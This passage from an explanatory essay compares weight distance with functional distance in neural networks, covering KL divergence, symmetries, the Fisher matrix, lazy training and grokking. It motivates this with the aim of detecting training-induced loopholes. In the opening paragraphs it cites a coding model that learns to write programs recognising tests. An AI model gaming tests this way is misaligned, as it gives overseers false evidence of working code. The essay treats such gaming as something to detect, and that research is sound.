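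The direction of KL matters for detecting loopholes. If the coding model from the previous section writes a test-recognising program with probability 0.001 before training and 0.5 afterwards, and everything else it might write counts as one alternative, KL(after‖before) is 2.76 and KL(before‖after) is 0.69. If training had instead reduced the probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the two values would swap. KL(P‖Q) penalises Q for underestimating P (*Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks*, 2025). KL(after‖before) is therefore better at detecting behaviour that training has added, and KL(before‖after) is better at detecting behaviour it has removed, which is why fine-tuning researchers have also tried KL as a predictor of forgetting.

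The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions. It averages KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the midpoint between P and Q, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. In the coding example it is 0.21 whichever network came first, so it cannot show whether the loophole appeared or disappeared.

A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the KL by sampling responses from P and averaging ln(P(y)/Q(y)). This requires only the probability that each model assigns to the sampled text. An average KL of 0.01 per word adds up to 5 over a 500-word response.

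The samples can also come from Q, if each is weighted by w = P(y)/Q(y). KL(P‖Q) is then the average of w ln w. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) uses this result to compare a model with itself, since the same weights can give slightly different probabilities under the numerical routines for training and for generating text. The functional distance is then nonzero even though the weight distance is exactly zero.

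The simplest functional measure is the disagreement rate, the share of reference inputs on which the two networks' top answers differ:

disagreement = (1/N) × (number of i for which the top answers of f and g differ)

It misses changes in confidence. A network whose probability for its top answer falls from 0.99 to 0.51 has not changed at all by this measure, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can count as a full disagreement. Accuracy also limits it. If the networks are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the inputs, then

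|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ e₁ + e₂

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) derives the upper limit on disagreement. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives both limits and describes a normalised version that shows where the disagreement falls between them.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers trained on a problem from number theory and finds that pairs of them gave the same answer on 99.2% of test inputs on average, even though the networks were far apart in weight space, with high-loss regions between them. This is good evidence that different weights can behave alike, but how surprising it is depends on how accurate the networks were. Two networks that are each right 99.5% of the time must agree on at least 99% of inputs, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

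### One pair of networks, several distances

Addition modulo 113, the task Nanda and colleagues studied, shows how much the reference inputs matter. Training on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs uses 3,831 and leaves 8,938 held out.

A memorising network and a generalising network both answer every training pair correctly, so they disagree on none of them. The generalising network is also right on every held-out pair, while the memorising network is right on about 1 in 113. They therefore disagree on about 99% of the held-out pairs, or roughly 8,859 pairs, which is about 69% of the whole table.

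The limits on disagreement confirm this. Over the whole table, the memorising network is wrong on 69% of pairs and the generalising network on none. The lower limit, |e₁ − e₂|, and the upper limit, e₁ + e₂, are therefore both 69%, so the disagreement rate must also be 69%.

Accuracy does not always determine how much two networks disagree. Two memorising networks from different random starts would have the same accuracy over the whole table, but they would disagree on about 69% of it if their wrong guesses were unrelated, and on none of it if their guesses were the same.

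KL divergence can distinguish two networks even when their disagreement rate is zero. If the generalising network gives a training pair's correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the memorising network gives it 0.6, their top answers match but their distributions differ.

### Following both distances through training

Benjamin and colleagues noted that many methods use the change in weights as a stand-in for the change in function, although nobody had tested how closely the two correspond. Theirs appears to be the first direct comparison. They mapped the paths of three training runs of a small convolutional network, which scans an image with the same small filters everywhere. For the same network, they also plotted weight distance against functional distance between successive updates, between successive epochs, and between the starting point and each later point.

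In all three comparisons, the same amount of weight movement changed the network's function more early in training than late. The ratio of functional distance to weight distance fell, then settled near a constant value around epoch 60, at about the time the test error stopped improving. The network was still moving in both weight space and function space at that point.

Part of the fall in the ratio of functional distance to weight distance is probably due to how the distances are measured. Benjamin and colleagues compared probabilities, and the distance between those has an upper limit, while weights can keep moving away indefinitely. If the weights kept drifting outwards during a run, the ratio measured from the starting point would eventually have to fall. That doesn't explain why the ratio also fell between successive updates.

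For most of training, epochs with more weight movement tended to bring less functional change. Without batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, it took larger weight changes to produce the same functional change. Removing weight decay as well made the functional change per epoch grow during training instead of shrinking. On handwritten digits, most of the functional change happened within the first epoch. In each case the ratio between the two distances kept changing, so there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

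A few hundred images were generally enough to estimate functional distance to within a few percent, though comparisons between epochs needed closer to a thousand. These figures are for an average over ordinary images, and samples of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. If a loophole affects one input in 10,000, a random sample of 300 inputs has about a 97% chance of containing no example of it.

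Benjamin and colleagues also used functional distance to control training. They trained a network on eight versions of the digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and stored 1,024 earlier examples along with the network's original outputs on them. Penalising changes in those outputs preserved performance on the first task better than retraining on the same stored examples. It also worked better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights, but not better than synaptic intelligence, another weight-based method.

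Elastic weight consolidation relies on an approximation that links the two kinds of distance. For a very small weight change Δ,

KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ₊Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly each weight and each pair of weights affect the output probabilities. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the entries for single weights and penalises a sum of the terms Fᵢ Δᵢ², where Δᵢ is the change in weight i. This is still a weight distance, but each weight's movement counts in proportion to its effect on the outputs. The approximation gets worse as Δ grows.

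In another experiment, the team penalized functional change at every training step. With ordinary gradient descent, a small digit-recognition network kept moving in function space long after its test error had levelled off. With the penalty, the function settled while the weights kept changing.

### Prediction space

Unlike weight distance, functional distance can be measured between two networks with different numbers of weights, as long as both give the same kind of output. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) uses this to place 2,296 training runs in one space, called prediction space. The runs covered five families of network design, three optimisers, and various batch sizes, learning rates and random starts. On CIFAR-10, each network outputs ten probabilities for each of 50,000 training images. Each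 set of ten adds up to 1, so nine of them determine the tenth, and a network's position has 450,000 coordinates.

They measured how far apart two networks were with the Bhattacharyya distance:

d_B(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) )

Here n runs over the images and c over the ten classes. For two identical networks, the inner sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If Q is the perfect network, which gives each correct label a probability of 1, the distance is exactly half the cross-entropy loss. With the training images as reference inputs, the ordinary training loss is therefore twice the functional distance from the current network to the perfect one. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes is ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, from the perfect one.

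Comparing runs epoch by epoch would be misleading, because a run that follows the same path twice as fast would look far away at every moment. Mao and colleagues indexed each run by its progress instead. The square roots of an image's ten probabilities form a vector of length 1, so they mark a point on a sphere, and the shortest route between two such points is an arc. The length of that route, averaged over the images, is the geodesic distance:

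d_G(P, Q) = (1/N) Σₙ arccos Σ_c √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) )

A network's progress is measured along the shortest route from predictions that give every class the same probability to perfect predictions. It is the position, from 0 to 1, of the point on that route nearest to the network's own predictions. Progress tracked error closely, with an R² of 0.95 on training images and 0.88 on test images.

The team recorded about 70 checkpoints per run, which gave 151,407 points, and used a relative of PCA to find the main directions in which they spread out. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between points, and 50 captured 98%. Network design separated the paths most clearly, followed by the optimiser, while weight decay and the random start made little difference. A larger network of the same design followed much the same path as a smaller one but got further along it in the same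 number of updates. Networks that had first learned random labels started from a very different place but soon joined the same path.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's warning applies here too, since a single random walk would also look low-dimensional on this measure. But Mao and colleagues pooled thousands of runs, and independent random walks in a large space move in unrelated directions. They found this pattern in the weights, where the share of variance along the top few components fell in proportion to the number of random starts. In prediction space, the runs kept to common directions, which is much better evidence of a shared route.

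Every group of networks took a path clearly different from the shortest one, the arc between ignorance and the perfect answers, perhaps because the networks learned easy images first and confusing ones last. The measured distances also depended on the reference inputs. By the end of training, the networks that had fitted the training images were at most about 0.02 from the perfect answers on those images but as much as 0.58 away on test images, where the designs were also easier to tell apart.

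Mao and colleagues attributed the shared route to the structure of typical data and to networks normally starting with roughly equal probabilities for every class. A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), analyses simpler linear models and argues that the task is the cause. Both explanations concern supervised classification, in which every input has a known right answer. This measure of progress has no obvious equivalent when a model learns from rewards, because there is no single endpoint to measure towards.

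### Newer measures

Recent methods are meant to compare networks without depending on the exact values of their weights. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which studies how tiny differences at the start of training grow, measures the L2 distance between the weights of two runs and how much the loss rises along the straight line between them. It also compares the signals in the last block of layers using an angle, which is 0 when the signals are equivalent and π/2 when they are unrelated. Finally, it searches for a reordering of one network's units that brings it closer to the other. If no reordering helps, the two networks may compute different functions, or the search may have missed one that would.

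*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares layers without using their weights. It records which sample inputs activate each unit, pairs up the units of two layers that respond most alike, and averages the remaining differences into a score between 0 and 1. *Through the Grapevine* (2025) uses a measure from topology, the mathematics of shape, to track how a two-class network's output function changes from epoch to epoch. These measures also depend on the inputs chosen, since a unit that responds only to unusual inputs will look inactive if the sample contains none.

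*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) connects weights and functions by comparing clouds of networks instead of single ones. It takes one probability distribution over weights from before training and one from after, then works out the distributions of outputs that they produce on a fixed reference dataset. With W for weights and F for outputs,

KL(F_after ‖ F_before) ≤ KL(W_after ‖ W_before)

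Turning weights into outputs can merge networks that behave alike, but it can't create differences that were absent from the weights. This doesn't bound the change in behaviour by weight distance alone, because the right-hand side also depends on the width of the clouds. If both clouds are bell-shaped with the same width s in every direction, their KL divergence is ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2s²), where θ and θ₀ are the centres. For the model with 7 billion weights and a distance of 8.4, that is 3.5 billion if s is 0.0001 and 87,500 if s is 0.02. The same weight distance can therefore allow a very large functional change or a much smaller one, depending on a width the researcher has to choose.

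## Why a small weight change can be a large functional change, and the reverse

How much a weight change alters a network's function depends on the map from weights to functions and on where in weight space the change happens. Even in a network with only two weights, the same change can have very different effects at different points.

### A network with two weights

The toy network f(x) = a·b·x computes the same function with weights (2, 3) as with (1, 6). Its output equals its input at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the functional distance between these two settings is zero on any reference inputs. The weight distance between them is √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9.04.

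The setting (100, 0.01) also returns the input unchanged. From there, increasing b to 0.02 is a weight distance of 0.01, and it doubles the output for every input. The first move is about 900 times as long as the second, and it has no effect on the output.

When a model's output is proportional to the product of its two weights, the starting point matters as much as the direction. From (1, 1), the shortest move that doubles the output is to about (1.414, 1.414), a distance of 0.59. From (100, 0.01), adding 0.01 to the second weight is enough. Both starting points give the same function, but the second is nearly 60 times closer to the doubled function.

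Training also proceeds at different speeds from the two points. Suppose the loss is half the squared error on one example. A very small gradient step then changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). With the same example, error and learning rate, one step changes the second network's function about 5,000 times as much.

### Weight changes that leave the function alone

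All the settings with ab = 1 lie on one curve, and moving along it doesn't change the function. Real networks have many such curves. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) uses the term "parameter space symmetry" for a transformation of the weights that leaves the function unchanged, and attributes much of the redundancy in networks to these symmetries.

One symmetry comes from ReLU, a common operation inside networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and the constant it adds by α, and divide its outgoing weights by α, the network therefore computes exactly the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) writes this out with a separate α for every hidden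 unit, so a network with 10,000 hidden units has 10,000 independent ways to change its weights without changing its function.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call two weight settings "observationally equivalent" if they give the same prediction on every input. Rescaling produces infinitely many such settings, some of them arbitrarily far apart. They were criticising the idea that networks generalise well when the loss around their final weights is flat, meaning that it rises slowly as the weights move away. They proved that, for almost any solution, rescaling can make the loss around it arbitrarily steep without changing the function. Sensitivity to small weight changes therefore depends on the particular weights, not only on the function they compute.

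Reordering hidden units is another symmetry. If B holds the weights into a layer and C the weights out of it, shuffling the rows of B and the columns of C in the same way leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (2026) sets out. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. If the weights are independent and centred on zero, randomly shuffling every hidden layer moves the network by roughly 1.4 times its weight norm, further than setting every weight to zero would. This symmetry matters most when researchers compare separately trained networks.

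Linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar operation between layers, allow even more weight changes that leave the function the same. Any invertible change to one layer can be undone by the next, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses this to show that such networks can compute the same function with quite different internal signals. Other weight changes preserve a function only roughly. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) re-initialised the layers of a ReLU network one at a time, discarding what each had learned. This had little effect on the network's predictions for any of the four middle layers, but a larger effect for the first and last.

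Ordinary gradient descent tends to move little along these curves. The loss is constant along them, so the gradient is perpendicular to them, and with infinitely small steps training keeps a² − b² constant in the two-weight network. But weight decay steadily shrinks the gap between a² and b², while the loss keeps the product near its target. With weight decay, a network that had already learned to return its input with weights (10, 0.1) would drift to somewhere near (1, 1), a distance of about 9, and its behaviour would barely change.

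Larger networks also seem to recover from extreme rescaling of their weights. In image-classification experiments, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reports that rescaling the weights greatly changed the flatness of the loss, but a little more training returned it to a typical value.

### The first-order formula

Wentworth's linear approximation gives the effect of a small weight change Δ on a network's outputs for an input x:

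f(x, θ + Δ) − f(x, θ) ≈ J(x) Δ

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates of change in that approximation, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. In the two-weight network, J(x) is the single row (bx, ax). At (a, b) = (100, 0.01), an input of 1 gives an output change of about 0.01Δa + 100Δb, so a small change in b has about 10,000 times the effect of an equal change in a.

For a single output, the formula multiplies the length of Δ, the length of the Jacobian's row, and the cosine of the angle between them. Weight distance is only the first of these. The angle can matter a lot in a large network, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. With 7 billion weights, the typical cosine is about 1/84,000, so a random weight change typically moves the output about 84,000 times less than a change of the same length along the row. Because training changes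 the weights in directions that aren't random, adding random noise of the same length to a network is a poor guide to how much training could have changed it.

Many directions have no first-order effect on any training example. Each output on each example gives J one row, and a row can rule out at most one independent direction. If a network has 25 million weights and gives ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, J has 500,000 rows, so at least 24.5 million independent directions leave all those outputs unchanged to first order. The blog post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* uses the term "behavior manifolds" for the surfaces that these directions trace out. All the networks on one surface behave identically on the training set, though not necessarily on other inputs.

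Suppose a linear model's output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Changing θ₂ by 1,000 then has no effect on the training outputs, but it changes the output on the input (0, 1) by 1,000.

The hope in the post was that the dimension of these surfaces would predict which solution training finds, because a larger surface should attract training from a larger region. But dimension was not a good predictor in very small networks, with about 20 weights and four training examples.

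### From weight change to KL divergence

The Fisher matrix F, which elastic weight consolidation uses to decide which weights to protect, follows from the Jacobian. The simplest case is a network whose output is the centre of a bell curve with fixed width β. The KL divergence between two such curves is exactly the squared difference between their centres divided by 2β², as *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) explains. Putting the first-order formula in place of the difference gives

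KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ (JᵀJ / β²) Δ = ½ ΔᵀFΔ

averaged over the reference inputs. KL is therefore about half the squared length of the weight change, with the length measured by F instead of by ordinary geometry. For outputs that are probabilities over words, F contains an extra factor for how the probabilities respond to the network's raw scores, but the form is the same.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) shows that the error in this formula is third order in Δ, so it becomes negligible for small enough changes. KL(after‖before) and KL(before‖after) have the same leading term, so they are nearly equal for a tiny change, though the choice between them matters a lot for detecting a new loophole.

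The two-weight network shows how badly the formula can do at longer range. This table takes x = 1 and β = 1.

| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Weight distance | KL from the formula | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0.01) | (100, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (100, 0.01) | (100.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.000000005 | 0.000000005 |
| (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | 32.8 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.5 |

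The first two moves have the same length, but their KLs differ by a factor of 100 million. The formula is accurate for both because each changes only one weight. It is inaccurate for the other two. The move to (10, 0.1) follows a curve, which the formula replaces with a straight line. The move to (2, 0) starts in a direction with no first-order effect but ends at a network that outputs zero for every input. When F predicts no change, the prediction is reliable only for short moves.

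F can also be used in training. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss as fast as possible per unit of weight distance, whereas natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F to lower the loss as fast as possible per unit of KL, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) describes. "Nearby" therefore means something different for each method. For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical versions of natural gradient descent have to approximate it.

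### Many layers

The two-weight network has an exact limit on how much its function can change, and it extends to deeper networks. If a changes by Δa and b by Δb, the output's relative change is at most

(1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1

*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) starts from this case. Doubling b alone gives a limit of 100% on the relative change in the function, which equals the actual change. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) gives a limit of 1,800%, although the function doesn't change.

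They then prove a similar result for a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers in which each multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies a simple operation such as ReLU to every entry of the result. For L layers,

relative output change ≤ (βκ²/α)^L × [ (1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1 ]

‖W‖ is the L2 length of all the entries in a matrix. The quantities in the first factor come from two conditions:

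1. The operation between layers must pass on between α and β times the length of any signal, and of any difference between two signals.
2. No weight matrix, before or after the change, may stretch one direction more than κ times as much as another. The same must be true of each matrix of changes. Mathematicians call this ratio the condition number.

If each of 50 layers changes by 1% of its length, the part in square brackets is 1.01⁵⁰ − 1, or about 0.64. The outputs can then change by 64% even when the first factor is at its minimum of 1. Adding up the layers' changes would give 50%, and the gap widens quickly with larger changes. At 10% per layer, the outputs can change by more than 100 times their original size.

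A network that multiplies its input by 50 weights in turn, all equal to 1, can reach this limit. Raising each weight by 0.01 multiplies the output by 1.64. Raising half of them by 0.01 and lowering the rest by 0.01 covers the same weight distance, about 0.07, but changes the output by only 0.25%. Small changes compound across layers only if they push the output in the same direction.

In realistic networks the first factor dominates. Suppose β equals α and the weight matrices stretch no direction more than 1.1 times as much as another (κ = 1.1), which is unusually even. The factor is then 1.21⁵⁰, about 13,800, and the limit rises from 64% of the size of the original outputs to nearly 9,000 times their size. With κ = 2 the factor is about 10³⁰. The theorem still holds, but its limit is too large to rule out any realistic change in the outputs.

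The bound is also only an upper limit, so it can show that a small weight change had a small effect but never that a large weight change had a large one. Where its conditions hold, it covers every nonzero input, including unfamiliar ones. The argument that small weight changes imply an absence of loopholes would need this kind of guarantee, but it is hard to get a small enough number from the bound. Even a small relative change in outputs can alter a decision. If a network scores two answers at 5.0 and 4.9, swapping those scores is a 2% change that reverses the network's choice, while doubling both is a 100% change that leaves the choice the same.

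The conditions also exclude some common cases. ReLU fails the first because it can reduce a signal to zero, so Bernstein and colleagues model it with α = β = ½. Low-rank adaptation fails the second because its change BA has no effect in most directions, which makes its condition number infinite. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that real training may violate the second condition, and suggest that a little noise in the updates will often fix this.

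For practical use they set the first factor to 1 and applied the bracketed product to the gradient, an assumption they call deep relative trust. To test this, they trained perceptrons with 2 and 16 layers on handwritten digits. At ten points in training, they froze the networks, moved every layer along the gradient by the same relative amount, and measured the loss and the change in gradient. Both grew roughly exponentially with the size of the move in the 16-layer network, and much more mildly in the 2-layer network. This supports the role of depth, though the experiment measured loss and gradient rather than the change in the network's outputs, and only along one especially sensitive direction.

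Many modern networks, including transformers, have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that these connections make a network behave as if it were shallower. Their optimiser changes each layer by a fixed percentage per step, and 1% worked on four standard tasks using networks with skip connections, including a transformer, without any adjustment for depth. The 64% figure may therefore overstate the sensitivity of a 50-layer language model, but nobody has shown by how much.

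### Lazy training

Tiny weight changes can also have a large effect when a network is wide. Suppose a network has n weights of size about 1, and each affects the output at a rate of about 1/√n. This happens, for example, when a two-layer network adds up its hidden units' signals and divides by the square root of their number. Training can then raise the output by about 1 by moving every weight 1/√n in whichever direction raises the output, because each of the n weights contributes about 1/n.

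If a network has a million weights with a norm of 1,000, and each weight moves by 0.001, the weight distance is 1, or 0.1% of the norm. If the weights had moved just as far in random directions, their contributions to the output would mostly have cancelled, and the output would have changed by about 0.001.

The outputs can go from random to correct while each weight barely moves. The Jacobian barely changes either, which makes training lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the paths of the real network and its linear approximation stay close until training stops.

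They trace the effect to scale more than to width. For a squared-error loss, training is lazy when this ratio is much smaller than 1:

ρ = (distance from the starting outputs to the targets) × ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

Df is the Jacobian at the start and D²f measures how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move. A small ρ means that the outputs can reach their targets before the Jacobian has changed noticeably. (The reverse doesn't follow, since training can be lazy even when ρ is large.)

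The two-weight network can train either way. When it doubles its output starting from weights (1, 1), ρ is 0.5 and the shortest route changes the Jacobian by 41%. When it starts from (100, 0.01), ρ is 0.0001 and the Jacobian changes by 0.01%. The function changes by the same amount in both cases.

Multiplying a network's output by a large constant also makes training lazy if the output starts near zero. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the weight distance then shrinks in inverse proportion to the constant. Almost any model can be made lazy this way. For a two-layer network with m hidden units, dividing the sum of their signals by √m leads to lazy training as m grows, while dividing by m does not. Networks with the standard random starting weights also become lazy as the widths of all their layers grow without limit.

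This is the regime that Wentworth's tangent-space account needs, and practical networks often leave it. Chizat and colleagues took VGG-11, an image-recognition network, and multiplied its output by larger and larger constants, up to ten million, before training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell substantially as the constant grew and then levelled off. They also trained much wider versions of two designs in both regimes. Accuracy on new images was as follows:

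| Network | Ordinary training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times as wide | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, 7 times as wide | 91.0% | 56.7% |

One check on laziness is the share of ReLU units that respond to the same inputs before and after training, which was 100% in the lazy networks. Those networks did worse than older methods that learn no features, the best of which scored 84.2%.

Part of the gap arose because the linear problem was hard to solve. The lazy networks fitted only 55% to 61% of their training images, although in principle they had enough weights to fit them all. Another team reached 77.4%, still well below 90%, with a linearised network designed to avoid this difficulty. The lazy description may do better on simple tasks, such as telling even digits from odd ones, where Mingard and colleagues found similar accuracy for both kinds of training.

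Lazy training lacks feature learning, in which hidden units change what they respond to. Chizat and colleagues showed this by training larger "student" networks on data generated by a "teacher" network with three hidden units. The students' units turned towards the teacher's three directions under ordinary training but hardly moved under lazy training. Both students fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the lazily trained one made larger errors on new data. Some researchers explain grokking as a late transition from lazy training to feature learning.

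In the lazy regime, training finds only nearby solutions and can miss better ones farther away. When a network has too few weights to fit all its training data, Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training converges to a local minimum, a point with lower loss than its surroundings but not necessarily the lowest overall. In their simulations, networks that started in the lazy regime ended with higher loss than networks of the same design that started with smaller weights. These experiments give little reassurance that large models also find only nearby solutions, because designers who want good performance have good reason to avoid the lazy regime.

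### Directions that matter only on unfamiliar inputs

*Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measured which directions in weight space training uses. It treated the whole training run as a function from starting weights to final weights and computed its Jacobian, the matrix that shows how a tiny change to the starting weights would alter the final ones. The network had 4,810 weights and one hidden layer of 64 units, and it was trained for 25 epochs to recognise small images of handwritten digits.

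Belrose and Scherlis then broke the table down into independent directions, each with a stretching factor. Training magnified nudges along a few hundred directions and shrank them along several hundred others. Along about 3,000 directions, nearly two-thirds of the total, the factor was almost exactly 1 and nudges kept their direction. They call these directions the bulk. For one bulk direction, they checked nudges from 0.001 to 1,000 in length, and all came through training nearly unchanged.

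To test what these directions do, the pair shifted the trained network's weights along each one and measured the KL divergence between its outputs before and after. On ordinary test digits, shifts along the bulk directions had virtually no effect, while shifts along the others had a noticeable one. On images of random noise, bulk shifts had about as much effect as the others. Bulk shifts were also no longer dramatically less important on digits with inverted colours.

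A second measurement supports this. In an untrained network, about 600 directions had almost no first-order effect on the outputs for test digits, and these overlapped strongly with the bulk. For noise images, about 65 directions had almost no first-order effect. Gradient descent seems to leave the bulk alone because moving along it doesn't change anything the loss depends on.

The input images largely determine which directions belong to the bulk. Two runs from different random starts had similar bulks, as did a run with correct labels and a run with shuffled labels. When a network was trained on noise images, the bulk almost disappeared. A network whose weights could move only within the bulk learned almost nothing, while one whose weights could move only outside it learned as well as usual.

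A trained network's response to very unfamiliar inputs thus depends partly on random starting values that training never changed. Two networks that differ only in those values would look identical on ordinary test images, and nothing in training would have brought them closer together.

Noise and inverted colours are extreme cases, however, so they are weak evidence about inputs that are only slightly unusual. The network was also tiny. Belrose and Scherlis repeated part of the analysis on LeNet-5, an image network with 61,706 weights, and again found that most of the stretching factors were very close to 1. The computation took hundreds of processor-days and did not produce the directions, so they could not check whether shifts along those directions also affect only unfamiliar inputs in the larger network.

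## Weight movement and functional change in grokking

Grokking looks like a small weight change with a large functional effect. A network that already fits its training data has almost no loss left to reduce, so its gradient is tiny, yet its held-out answers later go from nearly all wrong to nearly all right. Most of the evidence suggests that the weights still have to move substantially to reach a generalising solution, although many of the measurements cover a longer period than the one that matters.

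That period has two parts, a plateau and a rise. The plateau starts when the network fits its training data and lasts until held-out accuracy begins to climb. The rise is the climb itself, which took several times as long as the plateau in Power and colleagues' division run. Such curves look abrupt because researchers usually plot training steps on a logarithmic scale.

Memorising and generalising networks disagree on nearly all held-out pairs, so the functional distance between them is large. The remaining questions are how far the weights move between the two and whether the function changes only when accuracy does.

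### The falling weight norm

Liu and colleagues explain grokking through the weight norm. They trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step so that only their direction could change. Training loss is L-shaped as a function of the norm, high at very small norms and near zero above some threshold. Held-out loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point in a middle band called the Goldilocks zone.

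Suppose a network starts with a norm w₀ well above that band. In Liu and colleagues' account, it "first quickly moves to a nearby overfitting solution". The gradient almost vanishes there, and if weight decay is the only other force, the norm shrinks as

w(t) = w₀ e^(−γt)

where γ is the strength of the decay. Reaching the band at norm w_c takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the decay doubles the wait.

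The nearby solution in this account is therefore the memorising one. The triangle inequality gives a minimum for how far away the generalising one is, because the distance between two weight vectors is at least the difference between their lengths:

‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≥ | ‖θ₁‖ − ‖θ₂‖ |

Liu and colleagues trained a small "student" network on 100 examples from a "teacher" network of the same design. Held-out loss was lowest when the student's norm was close to the standard starting value. A student that starts at twice that value must lose about half its norm to get there, so its weights must move a distance of at least about half their starting norm. These students reached 95% training accuracy after the same number of steps at every weight decay setting, but the time they took to reach 95% held-out accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay. Students that started at half the standard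 norm generalised quickly at every setting.

Liu and colleagues also tracked the weight norm of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, using the setup of Nanda and colleagues. The norm rose to a peak while the network was overfitting, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the rise and underestimate how far the norm fell from its peak.

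Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with 384 combinations of width, data share, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked. Kataria tracked the weight norm every 100 steps in 20 runs, and 14 of these had a real delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 95% held-out accuracy. In all 14, the norm was lower at the end of the delay than at the start. The median ratio of the end norm to the start norm was 0.42, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.31 and 0.54.

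Writing θ_mem for the weights at the start of the delay and θ_gen for those at the end, the triangle inequality gives, for the median run,

‖θ_gen − θ_mem‖ ≥ ‖θ_mem‖ − ‖θ_gen‖ = (1 − 0.42) ‖θ_mem‖ = 0.58 ‖θ_mem‖

The weights moved by at least 58% of the memorising norm. For the middle half of the runs, this lower bound was between 46% and 69%. These figures cover the whole plateau and most of the rise.

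The weights must have moved more than 58%, because they would have moved exactly 58% only by shrinking straight towards zero, which would have left the network's answers unchanged. Kataria's network, as the paper writes it, has no constant terms, and each input passes through four sets of weights in turn: the learned codes for the two numbers and then three matrices. Multiplying all the weights by 0.42 therefore multiplies every output by 0.42⁴, or about 0.03. This makes the network less confident but keeps the ranking of its answers the same. Since its held-out answers did change, the weight vector must also have turned.

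The distance between the two weight vectors depends on the angle between them as well as their norms. With a norm ratio of 0.42, the distance is 65% of the memorising norm if the cosine similarity is 0.9, 87% if it is 0.5, and 108% if the vectors are at right angles. Kataria reports the norms but not the angles, so the distance can't be determined from the study.

The fall in the norm does not closely match the rise in accuracy. Kataria found that the norm decreased steadily during the memorisation phase, so the weights were already moving a long way before held-out accuracy improved. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), two networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data generalised very differently, yet their norms followed largely the same smooth downward curve, with no visible change when generalisation began.

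Kataria conjectures that generalisation begins when the norm falls to between 0.3 and 0.5 of its value at memorisation. But a quarter of the 14 runs had ratios of 0.54 or more, so this range looks too narrow. The norm at memorisation did not help predict when a run would generalise (rank correlation 0.06). Kataria also says that runs whose norm fell faster generalised sooner, but gives no figure for this, and the paper's appendix lists a similar claim as a prediction still to be tested.

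It is also unclear whether the shrinking weight norm causes generalisation or follows from it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) contrasts two explanations. Liu and colleagues propose that the shrinking norm brings the network to where it can generalise. Varma and colleagues argue that the network first finds an efficient way to compute the answers, and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy. The total distance could be the same under both explanations, but the order of events would differ.

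One of Liu and colleagues' experiments shows that a network can generalise without its weight norm falling. They started the transformer at 0.8 times the usual initial norm and held it there throughout training. Training and held-out accuracy improved almost together. Because the norm was fixed, the network reached a generalising solution by changing only the direction of its weight vector.

### A path with one main direction

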